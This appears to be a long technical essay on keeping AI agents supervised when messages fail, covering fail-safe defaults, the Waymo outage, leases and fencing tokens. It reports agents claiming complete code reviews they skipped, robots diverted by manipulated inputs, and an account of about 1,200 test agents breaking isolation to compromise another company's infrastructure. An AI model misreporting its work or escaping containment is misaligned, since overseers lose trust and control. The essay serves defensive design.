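Context shortening happens often enough to plan for. Zhu and colleagues found at least one instance in 9.7% of sessions, and those sessions had 3.7 on average. In 86.5% of cases, the shortening came in the middle of a task rather than when the user sent a new message. In the records that *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* examined, 99% of the shortenings removed more than 70% of the context.

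Suppose the supervisor tells the migration agent at minute 2 not to delete the old copy without approval, and the agent confirms. At minute 50 the software replaces the agent's history with a summary that describes the copying in detail but omits the instruction. The supervisor still has the confirmation on record, but it shows only that the instruction was in the agent's context at minute 2. Resending a message until it gets through does not solve this problem, because the network has lost nothing.

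Summaries can also change the information they keep. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* warns that a summary may turn "not checked" into "verified". It also notes that models sometimes fail to use information in the middle of a long prompt.

It is less clear how often agents lose an instruction that matters. *Token Coherence* (Parakhin, 2026) cites an analysis of 1,642 multi-agent runs, 2.8% of which showed lost conversation history. That category includes much more than forgotten prohibitions, and it may exclude losses that had no visible effect.

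Parakhin proposes a protocol modeled on processors, whose cores keep local copies of shared memory. A central store numbers the versions of each shared document and marks an agent's copy as invalid when someone changes the original. The protocol guarantees that no agent works from an outdated copy for more than K steps. A supervisor could keep its current instructions in such a document, and the agent would then have to fetch any change within K steps.

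A five-step limit still doesn't cap the delay in minutes, since a single step can last several minutes or longer. The protocol also can't ensure that the model follows the right text once it is in the context. For the migration, it is safer to enforce the rule at the database by denying the agent permission to delete the old copy until the approval exists. The software can also reinsert the most important instructions after every summary, which adds little overhead and helps with rules that no permission system can express.

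### Missing messages and false ones

The 29,000 test runs cited in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* come from *When Messages Go Wrong* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave teams of agents 100 tasks, such as administering a website or repairing software, and interfered with the messages between them. Some messages disappeared or missed their deadline. Others were incomplete, contained false content, or were replaced by old ones.

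Zhou and colleagues then counted silent failures, in which the team carried on without any immediate sign of trouble and later failed the task:

| Fault | Share of failures that were silent |
|---|---|
| Part of the message missing | 76.2% |
| False content | 26.3% |
| Old message in place of a new one | 10.0% |
| Request lost | 2.3% |
| Results lost on the way to the next agent | 0% |
| Results too late | 0% |

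Timeouts catch missing messages, which are the easiest fault to detect, but an incomplete report can pass as a normal one. The figure for incomplete messages depends partly on the definition of failure, because a run could fail for lack of required evidence even if its final answer was right. A supervisor can reduce the risk of accepting incomplete reports by having ordinary software reject any that lack a required field.

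The experiments also confirm that a timeout reveals little about its cause. When Zhou and colleagues added the same fixed delay to the network, 58.3% of runs had a late message and 41.7% had a timeout. Lost data, broken connections and temporary network splits caused timeouts too.

Whether a team recovered depended mainly on whether it could get the missing information again. In one set of 110 runs, the result of a tool call went missing while an agent was still working through a website. The agent later received another table of data in 82 of these runs, and 74 of those succeeded. All 28 runs without another table failed. Rearranging the team so that results had another path fixed 19% to 27% of failed runs, while changing the model fixed at most 4.5%.

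#### Reports that are not true

An agent that crashes may still appear to report success. Among 58 failed runs of one multi-agent system, *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* found 26 in which the model provider's content filter had stopped the coordinating agent. The surrounding software then issued a final answer that no agent had written. A supervisor that waits only for a final answer would have received one on time and missed the crash.

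Agents also misreport their own work. The same paper cites tests in which coding agents skipped some of the files they had to review in 68% of runs. In 80% of those runs, they claimed a complete review or did not disclose the gap. In other tests it cites, agents flagged a tool's explicit error message in 91% of trials, but a plausible wrong value in only 59%. The supervisor should therefore check a "Migration complete" message against the new database before it approves the deletion.

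An agent could also stay silent deliberately, so a supervisor should not make the safety of an irreversible action depend on silence being accidental.

### Waiting for a person

People's response times vary far more than those of models. In the sessions that Zhu and colleagues studied, the slowest 1% of model outputs took about four times as long as the 90th percentile. For users' next messages, the ratio was about 40. To cut the share of replies it misses from 10% to 1%, a supervisor would have to extend its wait from 21 minutes to almost 14 hours.

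Many of these users had probably gone home or turned to other work, and most had not received an urgent request for approval. Approvals may be much faster while a developer is at the keyboard. Zhu and colleagues measured how much of the time around each Codex tool call was not spent executing it. This extra time, which may include waiting for approval, exceeded ten seconds in only 1% of calls. But a supervisor cannot assume that the developer is at the keyboard, especially in a session that lasts for days.

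Long pauses are normal in commercial use too. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* found that half of coding sessions spent at least 80% of their lifetime waiting. Most pauses lasted one to ten minutes, and some overnight. Like *ASP*, the paper recommends reporting such waits as a separate state. It also recommends including the event or deadline that will end the wait, if known. A supervisor could then wait for the answer before starting its timeout.

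The first step after a pause may be slower than usual. Providers keep the model's intermediate results so that it need not process the whole context again at every step, but they delete these results after a while, in this case five minutes. This deletion happened at least once in 59% of sessions. A timeout based on steps taken during continuous work may therefore be too short for the first step after a person returns.

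#### One reviewer for many agents

A person who reviews actions for many agents can become overloaded, like a machine. Suppose a reviewer can handle 30 requests an hour and receives 33. The backlog grows by three an hour, so after eight hours, 24 requests are waiting and a new one will wait 48 minutes. The wait looked tolerable earlier in the day, and no single agent has done anything unusual.

An employer can limit the wait by requiring an answer within five minutes, but that may only produce hasty approvals, and it doesn't ensure that anyone has examined the action. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a study in which 36 people oversaw a coding agent. They were confident in their checks but missed defects that caused no visible error, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for specific evidence of a fault.

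The supervisor therefore needs a default that remains acceptable however long the person takes. For the migration, it can keep the old copy. Waiting for remote staff to respond would be a much worse default for a driverless taxi that has stopped in traffic.

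## What makes a default fail-safe

Keeping the old copy of the database on its server for another day costs little, so the reviewer can take until tomorrow to answer. A driverless taxi stopped in a traffic lane can't wait that long, because other vehicles are stuck behind it. The agent and the taxi both do nothing until somebody answers, and whether that is safe depends on what happens around them while they wait.

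### Fail-safe, fail closed and related terms

In 1975, the computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder published eight principles for protecting information in computer systems. Under the one they called fail-safe defaults, a system denies access unless someone has explicitly permitted it, rather than allowing everything that isn't forbidden. They preferred this because a user who lacks a permission soon complains, but if a designer forgets to forbid something, the system seems to work normally and the gap can go unnoticed.

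Massacci reports in *Is ‘deny access’ a valid ‘fail-safe default’ principle for building security* that security designers have always taken the fail-safe default principle to mean that a system should deny access when in doubt. But Smith's *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder’s 1975 Design Principles* (2012) illustrates the principle with a shop's emergency exit, which keeps outsiders from getting in but lets people inside get out in an emergency.

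Engineers use several terms for what a system does when part of it fails:

| Term | Meaning | A door with an electric lock |
|---|---|---|
| Fail closed | If the check gives no answer, the action does not happen | The badge reader gets no reply from its server, and the door stays shut |
| Fail open | If the check gives no answer, the action goes ahead | The badge reader gets no reply, and the door opens |
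| Fail-secure | A failure leaves the protected thing protected | The lock stays locked in a power cut |
| Fail-safe | A failure leads to the outcome that avoids the worst harm | People inside can always get out |
| Fail-operational | The system keeps doing its job despite the failure | A battery keeps the reader and the lock working |

"Fail closed" and "fail open" describe what a mechanism does when its check is unavailable, and an engineer can test for either by disabling the check. Calling a default "fail-safe" is a judgement about consequences. A lock that stays shut during a power cut is fail-safe on a cabinet of documents but could kill people on a hospital ward. A label can't replace that judgement, since at least one agent product has a "fail-safe mode" that lets actions through.

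For an agent, "fail closed" can mean blocking only the action that is waiting for a verdict or halting everything the agent is doing. During a data migration, for example, blocking only the deletion of the old copy lets the rest of the migration continue, whereas halting everything may leave a table half written. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) uses the second, broader meaning to describe what happens when the whole layer of checks around a robot crashes.

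### The argument for refusing on silence

Applied to a reviewer who does not answer, the case for failing closed has four steps:

1. The software can't tell from the silence what the reviewer would decide.
2. Nobody can undo some actions, such as deleting the only copy of a database.
3. Somebody can undo a refusal. The reviewer can approve the deletion tomorrow, and the agent can carry it out then.
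4. A wrong refusal therefore costs a delay, while a wrong permission costs the data for good. The software should refuse irreversible actions until an answer comes.

This holds even if reviewers nearly always approve. Suppose they reject one deletion in a thousand, and keeping an old copy for another day costs $5. If the answer would have arrived a day later, letting a request through after a day's silence saves $5 but carries a 0.1% risk of destroying data the reviewer would have protected. Refusing is cheaper whenever the data is worth more than $5,000.

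The third step is the weakest, because a later approval undoes a refusal only if the action would do as much good later as now. Deleting the old copy next week would free the same disk space, but sounding a fire alarm next week would not help the people who are in the building during the fire.

Refusing until an answer comes is safe regardless of timing only if waiting does no permanent harm, however long it lasts. If refusing starts to do permanent harm after ten minutes, an answer that takes eleven comes too late, just as a late objection does when the agent may delete the copy unless somebody objects.

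### When denying control does harm

Massacci traces the security designers' confidence to Saltzer and Schroeder's unstated assumption that people use the system to access information. A user who asks for a second file and doesn't get it still has the first one, so a failed request leaves things as they were. But when software controls a physical object and a request for control fails, the object carries on with whatever it was doing, and the person who wanted to change that can't.

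One of Massacci's examples is a heating system in the Finnish city of Lappeenranta. Attackers flooded its internet connection with traffic. This did not itself turn off the heating, but the heaters' software reacted to the lost connection by rebooting to try again. The connection was still down after each reboot, so the heaters kept rebooting and stopped heating. After a freezing week, the remedy was to disconnect the system by hand and reconnect it behind a firewall.

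A single reboot is a reasonable, reversible response to silence, but the designers had apparently not considered what would happen if the silence continued and the heaters kept rebooting. The heaters could have stopped after a set number of reboots and continued heating at their last settings, since they did not need messages to produce heat.

Massacci also cites the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in which pilots fought software acting on faulty sensor readings. On the Ethiopian Airlines flight of March 2019, the pilots tried to pull the nose up, and nine seconds later the software pushed it down again. The comparison with access control is loose, because the software did not check anyone's permission. The crashes still show that a system can be in a valid state by its own rules while the people who depend on it have lost control.

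Granting control to whoever asks would not solve the problem. Massacci imagines a pilot on the ground who could take over a troubled aircraft by satellite and fly it to safety, but a hijacker could try to use the same link. A 2011 US government catalogue of security measures tells organisations to choose between failing open and failing closed, but Massacci found no advice in it on how to choose.

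### Robots that halt in the middle of a task

Qin and colleagues had to make this choice for robots. Their software sits between an AI agent and the robot's motors, checks each proposed action against a set of rules, and monitors the action while it runs. If the software crashes, the robot halts. They concede that this conservative default may cause failures in time-critical work. A robot arm that halts while holding a heavy load above somebody leaves that person in danger.

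They recommend keeping very fast reactions, such as reflexive collision avoidance, in the robot's own controller, so that the robot can still avoid a collision when the layer above it is slow or has crashed. Braking that depends only on the vehicle's own clock and brakes applies the same remedy.

Their experiments also show that a robot needs a way to recover after it halts. In 1,000 simulated trials per condition, the robot recovered from 93% of failures when a separate component planned the recovery, but from only 31% without it. Rollbacks, which undo an action, succeeded only 53.3% of the time, partly because some of the robot's abilities had no rollback. The exact rates mean little because the trials involved no real robot and the simulation's assumptions set how often each rollback attempt worked. Still, a designer who relies on undoing a physical action should test the undo as carefully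 as the action.

*AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026) allows exceptions to the halt. A person signs a description of the robot's mission, including the objects, places and tools it may use, and ordinary software rejects any action outside it. The software also rejects actions if its information about the robot is out of date, the mission has expired, or the check itself produces an error. A separate policy authorises a few emergency actions in advance, such as stopping, releasing dangerous force, returning to a marked safe position and asking a person for help.

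Emergency actions answer the objection to halting only if each one suits the situation. Releasing force frees a trapped hand but drops a load, and a robot that stops on a level crossing is in more danger than one that keeps going. Chepuri and Srivastava therefore allow these actions only under narrow conditions that the robot's trusted sensors would have to confirm.

Conditions like these are easy to forget. In an early test, a robot was supposed to be allowed to return to base only when its battery was low, but the signed mission did not contain that condition. The software wrongly accepted a return because it could enforce only the conditions written in the mission. It rejected the same action after the missing condition was added.

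An attacker can also abuse an emergency action. Chepuri and Srivastava cite research on attacks that keep a robot stopped by feeding it false but plausible warnings. In their own trials, they made 240 attempts to divert AI-controlled robots from their missions. The models went along with 109 of these, all of which the software blocked. The attempts involved things like changed destinations and substituted objects, so the results provide little evidence of how well the emergency actions would work for a robot that had lost contact with its supervisor.

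### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off many traffic lights. Waymo had designed its driverless taxis to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns. A car could also ask remote staff to confirm that it should go. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many asked for confirmation that a backlog formed, and some of the waiting cars added to the congestion.

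Waymo (2026) described the default more exactly in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates the service. A car that has asked for confirmation waits until a person answers, usually promptly. Some lights were dark from noon, but the cars had few problems until about 5 p.m., when requests rose far above normal. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m.

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars operated in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, almost two per car. In over 96% of cases, the car eventually drove on by itself. Waymo points out that some of these stops had other causes, such as ordinary traffic.

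*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) describes the harm some of the stops did. A stopped Waymo car blocked an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late, and another blocked a fire crew heading to a fire. Stopped cars also delayed public transport in seven reported incidents, once for 41 minutes. The city counted 42 reported incidents with driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. It cautions that its records were not meant to measure such effects and that the power cut caused much of the disruption.

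The ambulance case is a counterexample to the third step of the argument for refusing. Remote staff could still tell the car to go, but by then the patient had already waited.

The backup also depended on people who were too busy to answer. Emergency dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for first responders, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. Suspending the service did not clear the streets immediately. Reports peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had told its cars to park or return to their depots.

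#### The same default on an ordinary day

Asking for confirmation was a reasonable rule if staff answered quickly. Suppose staff refuse one in every 1,000 of a car's requests to go, and wrongly going does as much harm on average as blocking a lane for 5,000 minutes. So going without confirmation does as much expected harm as blocking the lane for five minutes. The car should ask if staff answer within ten seconds, but if the wait is half an hour, it should go without confirmation or, better still, pull over where it blocks nobody.

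The numbers are invented. A real calculation would require the rate at which staff overruled the cars, which Waymo's accounts of the outage do not give. But a rule that is right on a quiet day can be wrong during an outage, even if the cars and staff perform just as well. Waymo set up its confirmations as a precaution when it had far fewer cars, and says they worked in smaller outages.

Philip Koopman, an expert on the safety of self-driving vehicles, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not appear to have failed. He called the event an "operational management failure". He seems right about the individual cars, since each one did what its designers intended. A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society notes that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have had to free particular cars first. A system that treats each request separately would not prioritize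 those cars' requests. The harm of one more waiting car also depends on how many are already waiting, so a designer can't judge the default by imagining a single car at an empty junction.

Waymo's remedy was to give its cars permission in advance. The company can now mark a whole region as having no power, and an internal alert warns staff when requests about dark signals rise suddenly. Waymo's Chinmay Jain explains in ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026) that cars with this information don't need to ask remote staff at dark lights. This would bring the cars closer to being fail-operational, because they would keep driving by a cautious rule when no person is available.

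But the instruction about the region is also a message, and it may not reach every car. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the power cut also knocked out mobile networks. In an earthquake or a fire, hundreds of cars might lose contact with remote staff at once. The cars need a rule they can follow on their own when that happens, and it has to include getting out of the way.

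### Drones and trains

A robotaxi can at least stop, but an aircraft in flight cannot simply do nothing. If a drone's remote pilot loses the control link, the drone follows a lost-link procedure chosen before the flight, such as circling at a set point, flying home or landing. The US Federal Aviation Administration's handbook for air traffic controllers ties this procedure to the drone's flight plan and lists a transponder code, 7400, that a drone can transmit to announce the loss. The European Union's product rules require many small drones to have a reliable and predictable way to regain the link or end the flight with less risk to others.

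Predictability partly makes up for the missing messages. Controllers who know where the drone will go can keep other aircraft away, even though nobody can give it new orders. An agent can have a lost-link procedure too. If the migration agent lost contact with its supervisor, it could finish the current batch of records, note where it stopped, close its database connection and wait. The supervisor would then know what to expect from the agent if it was still running but out of contact.

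Railways have a different advantage in that a train can usually stop safely. The European Train Control System can send trains their permission to move by radio. Each railway sets a timeout for how long a train may go without a new valid message, and chooses whether the timeout triggers emergency braking, ordinary braking or no reaction.

Even if the response to lost contact is "None", the on-board computer brakes the train before the point it already has permission to reach, unless further permission arrives. But during the silence, the control centre can't shorten that permission, for example because of an obstacle on the line. A short timeout limits that danger but stops more trains unnecessarily when the radio fails.

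A railway might reasonably choose different reactions for different lines, because stopping has risks too. A train that brakes in a long tunnel may strand its passengers there, and if the train is on fire, it is usually better to get it out of the tunnel before stopping. No single reaction is fail-safe everywhere, so the system lets people who know the line choose.

### Anyone who can cut the connection can halt the system

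The heaters in Lappeenranta failed because of an attack, and any system that stops on silence has a similar weakness. Sharma (2026), in *Ethical Hyper-Velocity (EHV)*, discusses it for a proposed system that controls AI agents in hospitals and other regulated settings. A protected part of the computer checks every action against the current rules. It must also regularly contact a remote authority, which confirms that the computer and its rules are genuine. In the hospital example, each confirmation lasts 60 seconds. If the next one does not arrive in time, the system denies every action:

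t − t_last > E ⇒ deny all actions

Here t is the current time, t_last is the time of the last confirmation, and E is how long a confirmation lasts.

An attacker who jams the network, or misdirects traffic meant for the authority, can therefore halt every agent in the affected area without breaking into any of them. With E at 60 seconds, an interruption of little more than a minute is enough. Sharma acknowledges this risk and accepts it so that agents never act on outdated rules. For places that need the agents to keep running, he recommends several network paths to the authority and a backup authority in another region, which he says reduce the risk but do not remove it.

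Backup paths work well against independent faults, but an attacker can block all of them. A single accident can also disable several systems, as the San Francisco power cut did with traffic lights and mobile networks.

Confirmations that stay valid longer would make a brief interruption harmless, but they also delay new rules. In Sharma's example, agents together take 500,000 actions an hour, so they could take about 8,200 under an outdated rule in the 59 seconds before the next confirmation. If a confirmation lasted ten minutes, they could take about 83,000. Sharma includes an emergency signal that forces an earlier update, but an attacker who can cut the connection can also block the signal.

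Sharma used a program to check all 324 distinct states of a small model of the design, and found none in which a forbidden action received permission. This is useful evidence that the permission logic works, at least in the small model, but not that halting is safe, because a system that refused everything would pass the same test. Sharma names medical monitoring and electricity grid control as cases where safety should come before continuous operation, but in both, continuous operation is a large part of safety. For example, a monitor that stops working when its network fails may miss a patient's cardiac arrest.

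None of this is a reason to fail open. If losing contact removed the checks, an attacker could cut the connection and have the agents act without supervision. It is better to limit what an attacker gains by halting the agents. The attacker achieves only a delay when waiting is harmless, as with the old copy of the database. Equipment that cannot safely wait needs a local rule that works without the network. For example, a patient monitor could keep sounding alarms at the last approved settings while the system blocks any change to a patient's medicine that a doctor has not confirmed.

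### Stopping in a safe state

A halt can be dangerous, so Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires that people can interrupt a high-risk AI system, with a stop button or something similar, in a way that lets it "come to a halt in a safe state". Article 15 lists backup or fail-safe plans as one possible way to make such a system robust, but it does not define a fail-safe plan or require one in every case.

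Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, argues that such provisions leave hard questions open, including what counts as a safe state, who may stop the system and when. He surveyed 40 AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contained binding requirements about stopping, and none fully specified how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve, or when the system may restart.

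Perez begins with an escalator, which has one of the simplest stop buttons. In February 2026, a man fell at the bottom of an escalator near Boston and his clothing caught in the steps. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes before a transit employee stopped the escalator, and he died ten days later. Pressing the button without cause can also do harm, since a sudden stop can injure riders. Perez contrasts the escalator with a process plant, where operators must shut down equipment in sequence. An agent in the middle of a database transaction is more like the plant, because it must take several steps in the right order to stop safely.

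A stop may also take effect too late or in only one place. Perez describes an internal test at OpenAI in July 2026 in which about 1,200 agents, supposed to be isolated from each other, found a way to communicate and broke out onto the internet. About 700 of them compromised Hugging Face's infrastructure. Hugging Face, another AI company, detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later.

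Perez proposes a legal duty to keep an agent stoppable at each place where somebody could halt it, and further safeguards for when the stop fails. One useful safeguard is to limit the irreversible changes an agent can make before a stop takes effect. Under partial synchrony, limiting the agent's speed does not achieve this. An agent allowed to delete one table an hour will have deleted 24 if the order to stop takes a day to arrive.

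A limit on the number of deletions works no matter how late the order to stop arrives. If each approval covers one table, the agent can delete only that table before it has to ask again. The database must enforce the limit, because an agent that ignores an order to stop may also ignore a limit in its instructions. If the reviewer stops answering, the agent runs out of irreversible actions it can take.

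### Choosing the default

The designer can choose a default for each action by asking whether anyone could undo it and whether waiting does harm. The answers have to hold for the longest possible wait and for all the agents that might be waiting at once. The answers can also change over time. Loading records into the new database is easy to undo until customers start to use them, so the software should treat it as irreversible from then on. The software should also treat any action that nobody has classified as irreversible.

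The difficult case is an irreversible action that cannot wait, because refusing it may do as much permanent harm as allowing it. The argument for refusing when no reply arrives does not settle this case. The designer can often avoid the dilemma by having the agent take a reversible action instead. Suppose an intruder is reading the old copy of the database and no reviewer is available. Deleting the copy would stop the leak but destroy the company's only complete set of records. Disconnecting the server from the network would also stop the leak, and someone could reconnect it later. Similarly, a car can pull over before it waits for an answer.

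If no such step exists, a person must decide in advance which harm to risk and write the exact conditions into the permission. The second and fourth defaults in the table work only if the agent already has permission for the step and can carry it out without receiving a message from anyone.

| Can someone undo the action? | Does waiting do harm? | Default when no answer comes | In the database migration |
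|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Wait for a set time, then go ahead and report it | Load a test batch into the new database |
| Yes | Yes | Go ahead at once and report it | Pause the copying when it slows down the live service |
| No | No | Refuse until an answer comes | Keep the old copy |
| No | Yes | Take a reversible step that limits the harm, and an irreversible one only if a person has approved it in advance for this situation | If an intruder is reading the old copy, disconnect its server and do not delete the data |

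## Permissions that expire by themselves

The migration agent has to ask before it deletes the old copy, so the supervisor can protect that copy by not answering. The agent doesn't have to ask before it writes to the new database, because it received that permission when the job began. If its reports stop at minute 12, the supervisor may want to withdraw the permission to write and give the job to a replacement. The obvious way to withdraw it is to send the agent a command to stop.

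That command has to cross the same channel that just failed to deliver the agent's reports, so it may not arrive either. The supervisor can keep resending it, but under partial synchrony, resending can't guarantee that it arrives by a given time.

In Andrew, a network file system from the 1980s, workstations kept local copies of files, and the server notified them when somebody changed an original. If the notice couldn't get through, the server accepted the change anyway, and the workstation could keep using its outdated copy. A check every ten minutes limited how long this lasted.

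*Leases* (Gray and Cheriton, 1989) discusses the Andrew file system and proposes a different arrangement, in which the server gives each workstation a lease, a permission that expires at a set time unless the workstation renews it. If someone wants to change a file on which a workstation holds a ten-second lease, the server asks the workstation for its consent. If the workstation doesn't answer, the server makes the change once the lease runs out. Unlike a permission that lasts until a stop command arrives, a lease ends even if no message gets through.

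### Making sure the agent stops first

The supervisor can safely start a replacement on the same records only if the first agent stops before the supervisor treats the agent's lease as over. The two machines have separate clocks, and messages between them may take any length of time.

The solution is for the agent and the supervisor to start counting at different moments. The agent counts the lease's duration, d, from when it sent the heartbeat that earned the lease, and stops a small margin, m, early. The supervisor counts d from when that heartbeat arrived. In *A Deterministic Security Runtime for LLM Agents on MPI and Batch-Scheduled HPC*, Metere (2026) uses this method to supervise AI agents on computing clusters.

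The margin must allow for differences between the clocks. If each clock's rate is off by at most ρ, then in t seconds of real time it advances by between (1 − ρ)t and (1 + ρ)t seconds.

1. In the worst case the agent's clock runs slow. The agent then stops at most (d − m) / (1 − ρ) seconds after it sent the heartbeat.
2. In the worst case the supervisor's clock runs fast. The supervisor then treats the lease as over no sooner than d / (1 + ρ) seconds after the heartbeat arrived. A heartbeat can't arrive before the agent sends it, so at least as much time has passed since the sending.
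3. The agent therefore always stops first if (d − m) / (1 − ρ) ≤ d / (1 + ρ). Solving for m gives

m ≥ 2ρd / (1 + ρ)

For a 60-second lease and a ρ of 0.0001, the margin is about 12 milliseconds. Even if the clocks are off by 1%, the margin is only 1.2 seconds.

The rule needs a limit on clock drift but none on message delay, so it works under partial synchrony. If the heartbeat takes 40 seconds to arrive, the supervisor waits until second 100, but the agent still stops just before second 60. If the supervisor's reply arrives at second 70, the lease has already expired and the agent can't use it. Delays reduce the agent's working time but never extend its permission past the end of the supervisor's count.

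In the PADRE train controller, the unit that had to stop measured time from when it received a message, so the other unit had to allow for the message's delay. Here the agent starts the exchange, so it knows when the exchange began.

Gray and Cheriton point out that clock errors are dangerous only when the clock runs fast on the side that grants the lease or slow on the side that holds it. The opposite errors only end leases early. A suspended machine can exceed the limit on clock drift, because some system timers stop during sleep. The software around the agent should use a timer that keeps counting during sleep and that nobody, including the model, can set back.

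The supervisor may also crash and lose its record of the leases it has granted. Gray and Cheriton suggest that it store only the longest term it ever grants and wait that long after a restart before granting conflicting permissions. If an old heartbeat arrives again, the supervisor could also treat it as a renewal and keep postponing the replacement. In Metere's system, each heartbeat has a number and can be used to obtain only one lease. In one test, an attacker replayed all 623 recorded heartbeats, and none of them renewed a lease.

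### Acting after the lease has ended

The agent's last action may take effect after its permission has expired, even if its timer runs out on time. Kleppmann (2016), in *How to do distributed locking*, gives the standard example. A program obtains a lease and then freezes, for instance because the language runtime has paused it to free unused memory. The lease expires during the pause, but when the program resumes, it carries on with the write it was about to make.

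Such pauses have sometimes lasted several minutes, and Kleppmann notes that HBase, a distributed database, once had this bug. Checking the lease again just before the write doesn't fix it, because the process can freeze between the check and the write.

For an AI agent, the gap between checking a lease and acting on it can be long even without a freeze. If the software checks the lease before it calls the model, and the model takes a minute to choose an action, the check is a minute old when the tool call starts. Checking right before the tool call shortens the gap but doesn't eliminate it.

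A request can also still be in the database's queue when the lease ends, even if the agent has followed every rule. No timer on the agent's side can recall the request.

#### How a fencing token works

The database can catch late requests if each one shows which grant of permission it belongs to. Each time the supervisor gives the job to an agent, it attaches a number higher than any before, which engineers call a fencing token. The agent sends this number with every request, and the database refuses any request whose number is lower than the highest it has seen. In the migration, this works as follows:

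1. At second 0, agent A sends a heartbeat. The supervisor grants it a 60-second lease with token 7.
2. At second 55, A's software finds that the lease is still valid and prepares to write a customer's address.
3. At second 56, the operating system pauses A.
4. At second 62, the supervisor's own count has ended, and it gives the job to agent B with token 8.
5. At second 70, B writes a newer address with token 8. The database records 8 as the highest token so far.
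6. At second 90, A wakes up and sends its write with token 7. The database refuses it.

Without the tokens, A would have replaced the newer address with the older one. The developers of etcd, a data store that also grants leases, publish two small programs that reproduce the fault and the fix.

In this example, token 8 first reaches the database at second 70. If A woke up at second 65, its write would still succeed. That does little harm if B overwrites the address anyway, but a deletion would be permanent. The supervisor should therefore register the new token with the database before treating the old lease as over. The database must also compare the token numbers in the same indivisible step as the write, because a request that was current on arrival may be outdated by the time it leaves the queue.

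*Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) applies fencing to agents that change their own code. Each new version is a successor that takes over its predecessor's permissions. If the system activates the successor in one step and blocks the predecessor in another, a crash in between can leave both active. Zhu and Wang's protocol records both changes in a single step. A separate program, the broker, checks every protected action against that record at the moment the action takes effect. The protocol's safety doesn't depend on when any message arrives, and in the paper's tests it held in all 16 crash scenarios and all 32 schedules with competing requests.

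The guarantee covers only actions that pass through the broker. Many of the tools an agent uses can't compare tokens:

| Tool | Can it refuse an old token? | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| A database the company runs | Yes, if every write includes the comparison | Nothing, once the database has the new token |
| Files on a shared disk | Usually only through a program placed in front of them | Writes that bypass the program |
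| Another company's email, payment or booking service | Usually not | The service carries out an old request late |
| A motor or valve | Only if its own controller makes the comparison | It continues the last movement it started |

For an outside service, the supervisor can route requests through a gateway that checks the token before forwarding them. The gateway then stops a paused agent's late email. But it can't recall an email it has already forwarded, and it could itself freeze between checking the token and forwarding the request. An irreversible action through an outside service therefore needs an approval that remains acceptable even if the action happens late.

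#### Letting the resource check the time

If the supervisor has lost contact with the database as well as the agent, it can't register a new token. The database can still refuse old requests if it checks for itself whether a permission has expired.

Deochake (2026), in *Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials*, proposes this for agents that start other agents. In his example, a coding agent starts 50 sub-agents and then begins to produce insecure code. The operator shuts it down, but the sub-agents hold credentials that are valid for an hour and keep publishing the faulty code. A stop command would have to reach all 50. Deochake ties their access to the parent's heartbeats instead:

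1. The parent signs a heartbeat every ten seconds. It contains the number of the current ten-second period.
2. A sub-agent attaches a recent heartbeat whenever it identifies itself to a resource.
3. The resource checks the signature with a stored key and compares the period with its own clock. If the heartbeat is too old, it refuses access.

Once the parent stops, no new heartbeats appear, and every sub-agent loses access within 40 seconds at the recommended setting. In an experiment with 49 agents on four levels, access ended within the calculated limit. The abstract reports a 90-fold reduction in how long access can outlast the parent compared with OAuth 2.0, a common standard for access credentials, but that figure assumes credentials that last an hour. Compared with the five-minute certificates that Deochake also considers, the reduction is 7.5-fold.

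Because the resource performs the check, a sub-agent that wakes from a long pause fails it. But a request that has already passed the check can still wait in a queue. Anyone who steals the parent's signing key can also keep producing heartbeats after the parent has stopped, so Deochake recommends keeping the key in protected hardware.

The earlier rule only needs clocks that run at nearly the same rate, but this method needs the parent's and the resource's clocks to agree on the time of day. With a ρ of 0.0001, two uncorrected clocks can drift 17 seconds apart in a day and two minutes in a week. If the resource's clock were two minutes behind, the 40-second limit would become 160 seconds. Deochake says the limit requires synchronized clocks but also that it holds through network splits of any length. Both can be true only if the machines can correct their clocks without the network, for example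 by satellite.

### What stops when a lease ends

A lease can cover everything an agent does or only some of its actions. Metere's system, published in October 2026, supervises agents that launch simulations on computing clusters, where one command can commit thousands of hours of machine time. The system always allows reversible actions and requires a live lease, granted by several coordinating computers, only for irreversible ones. This fits the earlier rule for choosing defaults, since an agent out of contact can keep doing work that someone could undo.

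In practice, the system is stricter than that. A small program beside each process checks the lease every 100 milliseconds and pauses the whole process, including its reversible work, when the lease has lapsed. A process can also ask for permission before an irreversible step and, if refused, stop at a convenient point. A process that doesn't ask may be paused in the middle of a write. Because these checks run beside the process and not at the resource, they leave the gap that Kleppmann describes.

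In one test, 16 AI agents worked under ten-second leases while Metere shut down two of the four coordinators, leaving too few to renew the leases. All 16 agents and the simulations they were running paused within eight seconds. The agents resumed about two seconds after the coordinators came back, and all 16 later exited on their own. No agent sent a request to its model during the pause, but one request sent before the pause still completed. Everything ran on a single machine, so the test provides little evidence about slow or unreliable networks.

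If a process still hasn't renewed its lease after a set number of new entries in the coordinators' shared log, the system expels it. The default is about two leases' worth of entries. If the coordinators fail, the log stops growing and the count stops too, so the agents pause but keep their membership. Any supervisor could likewise exclude its own downtime when it measures how long an agent has been silent.

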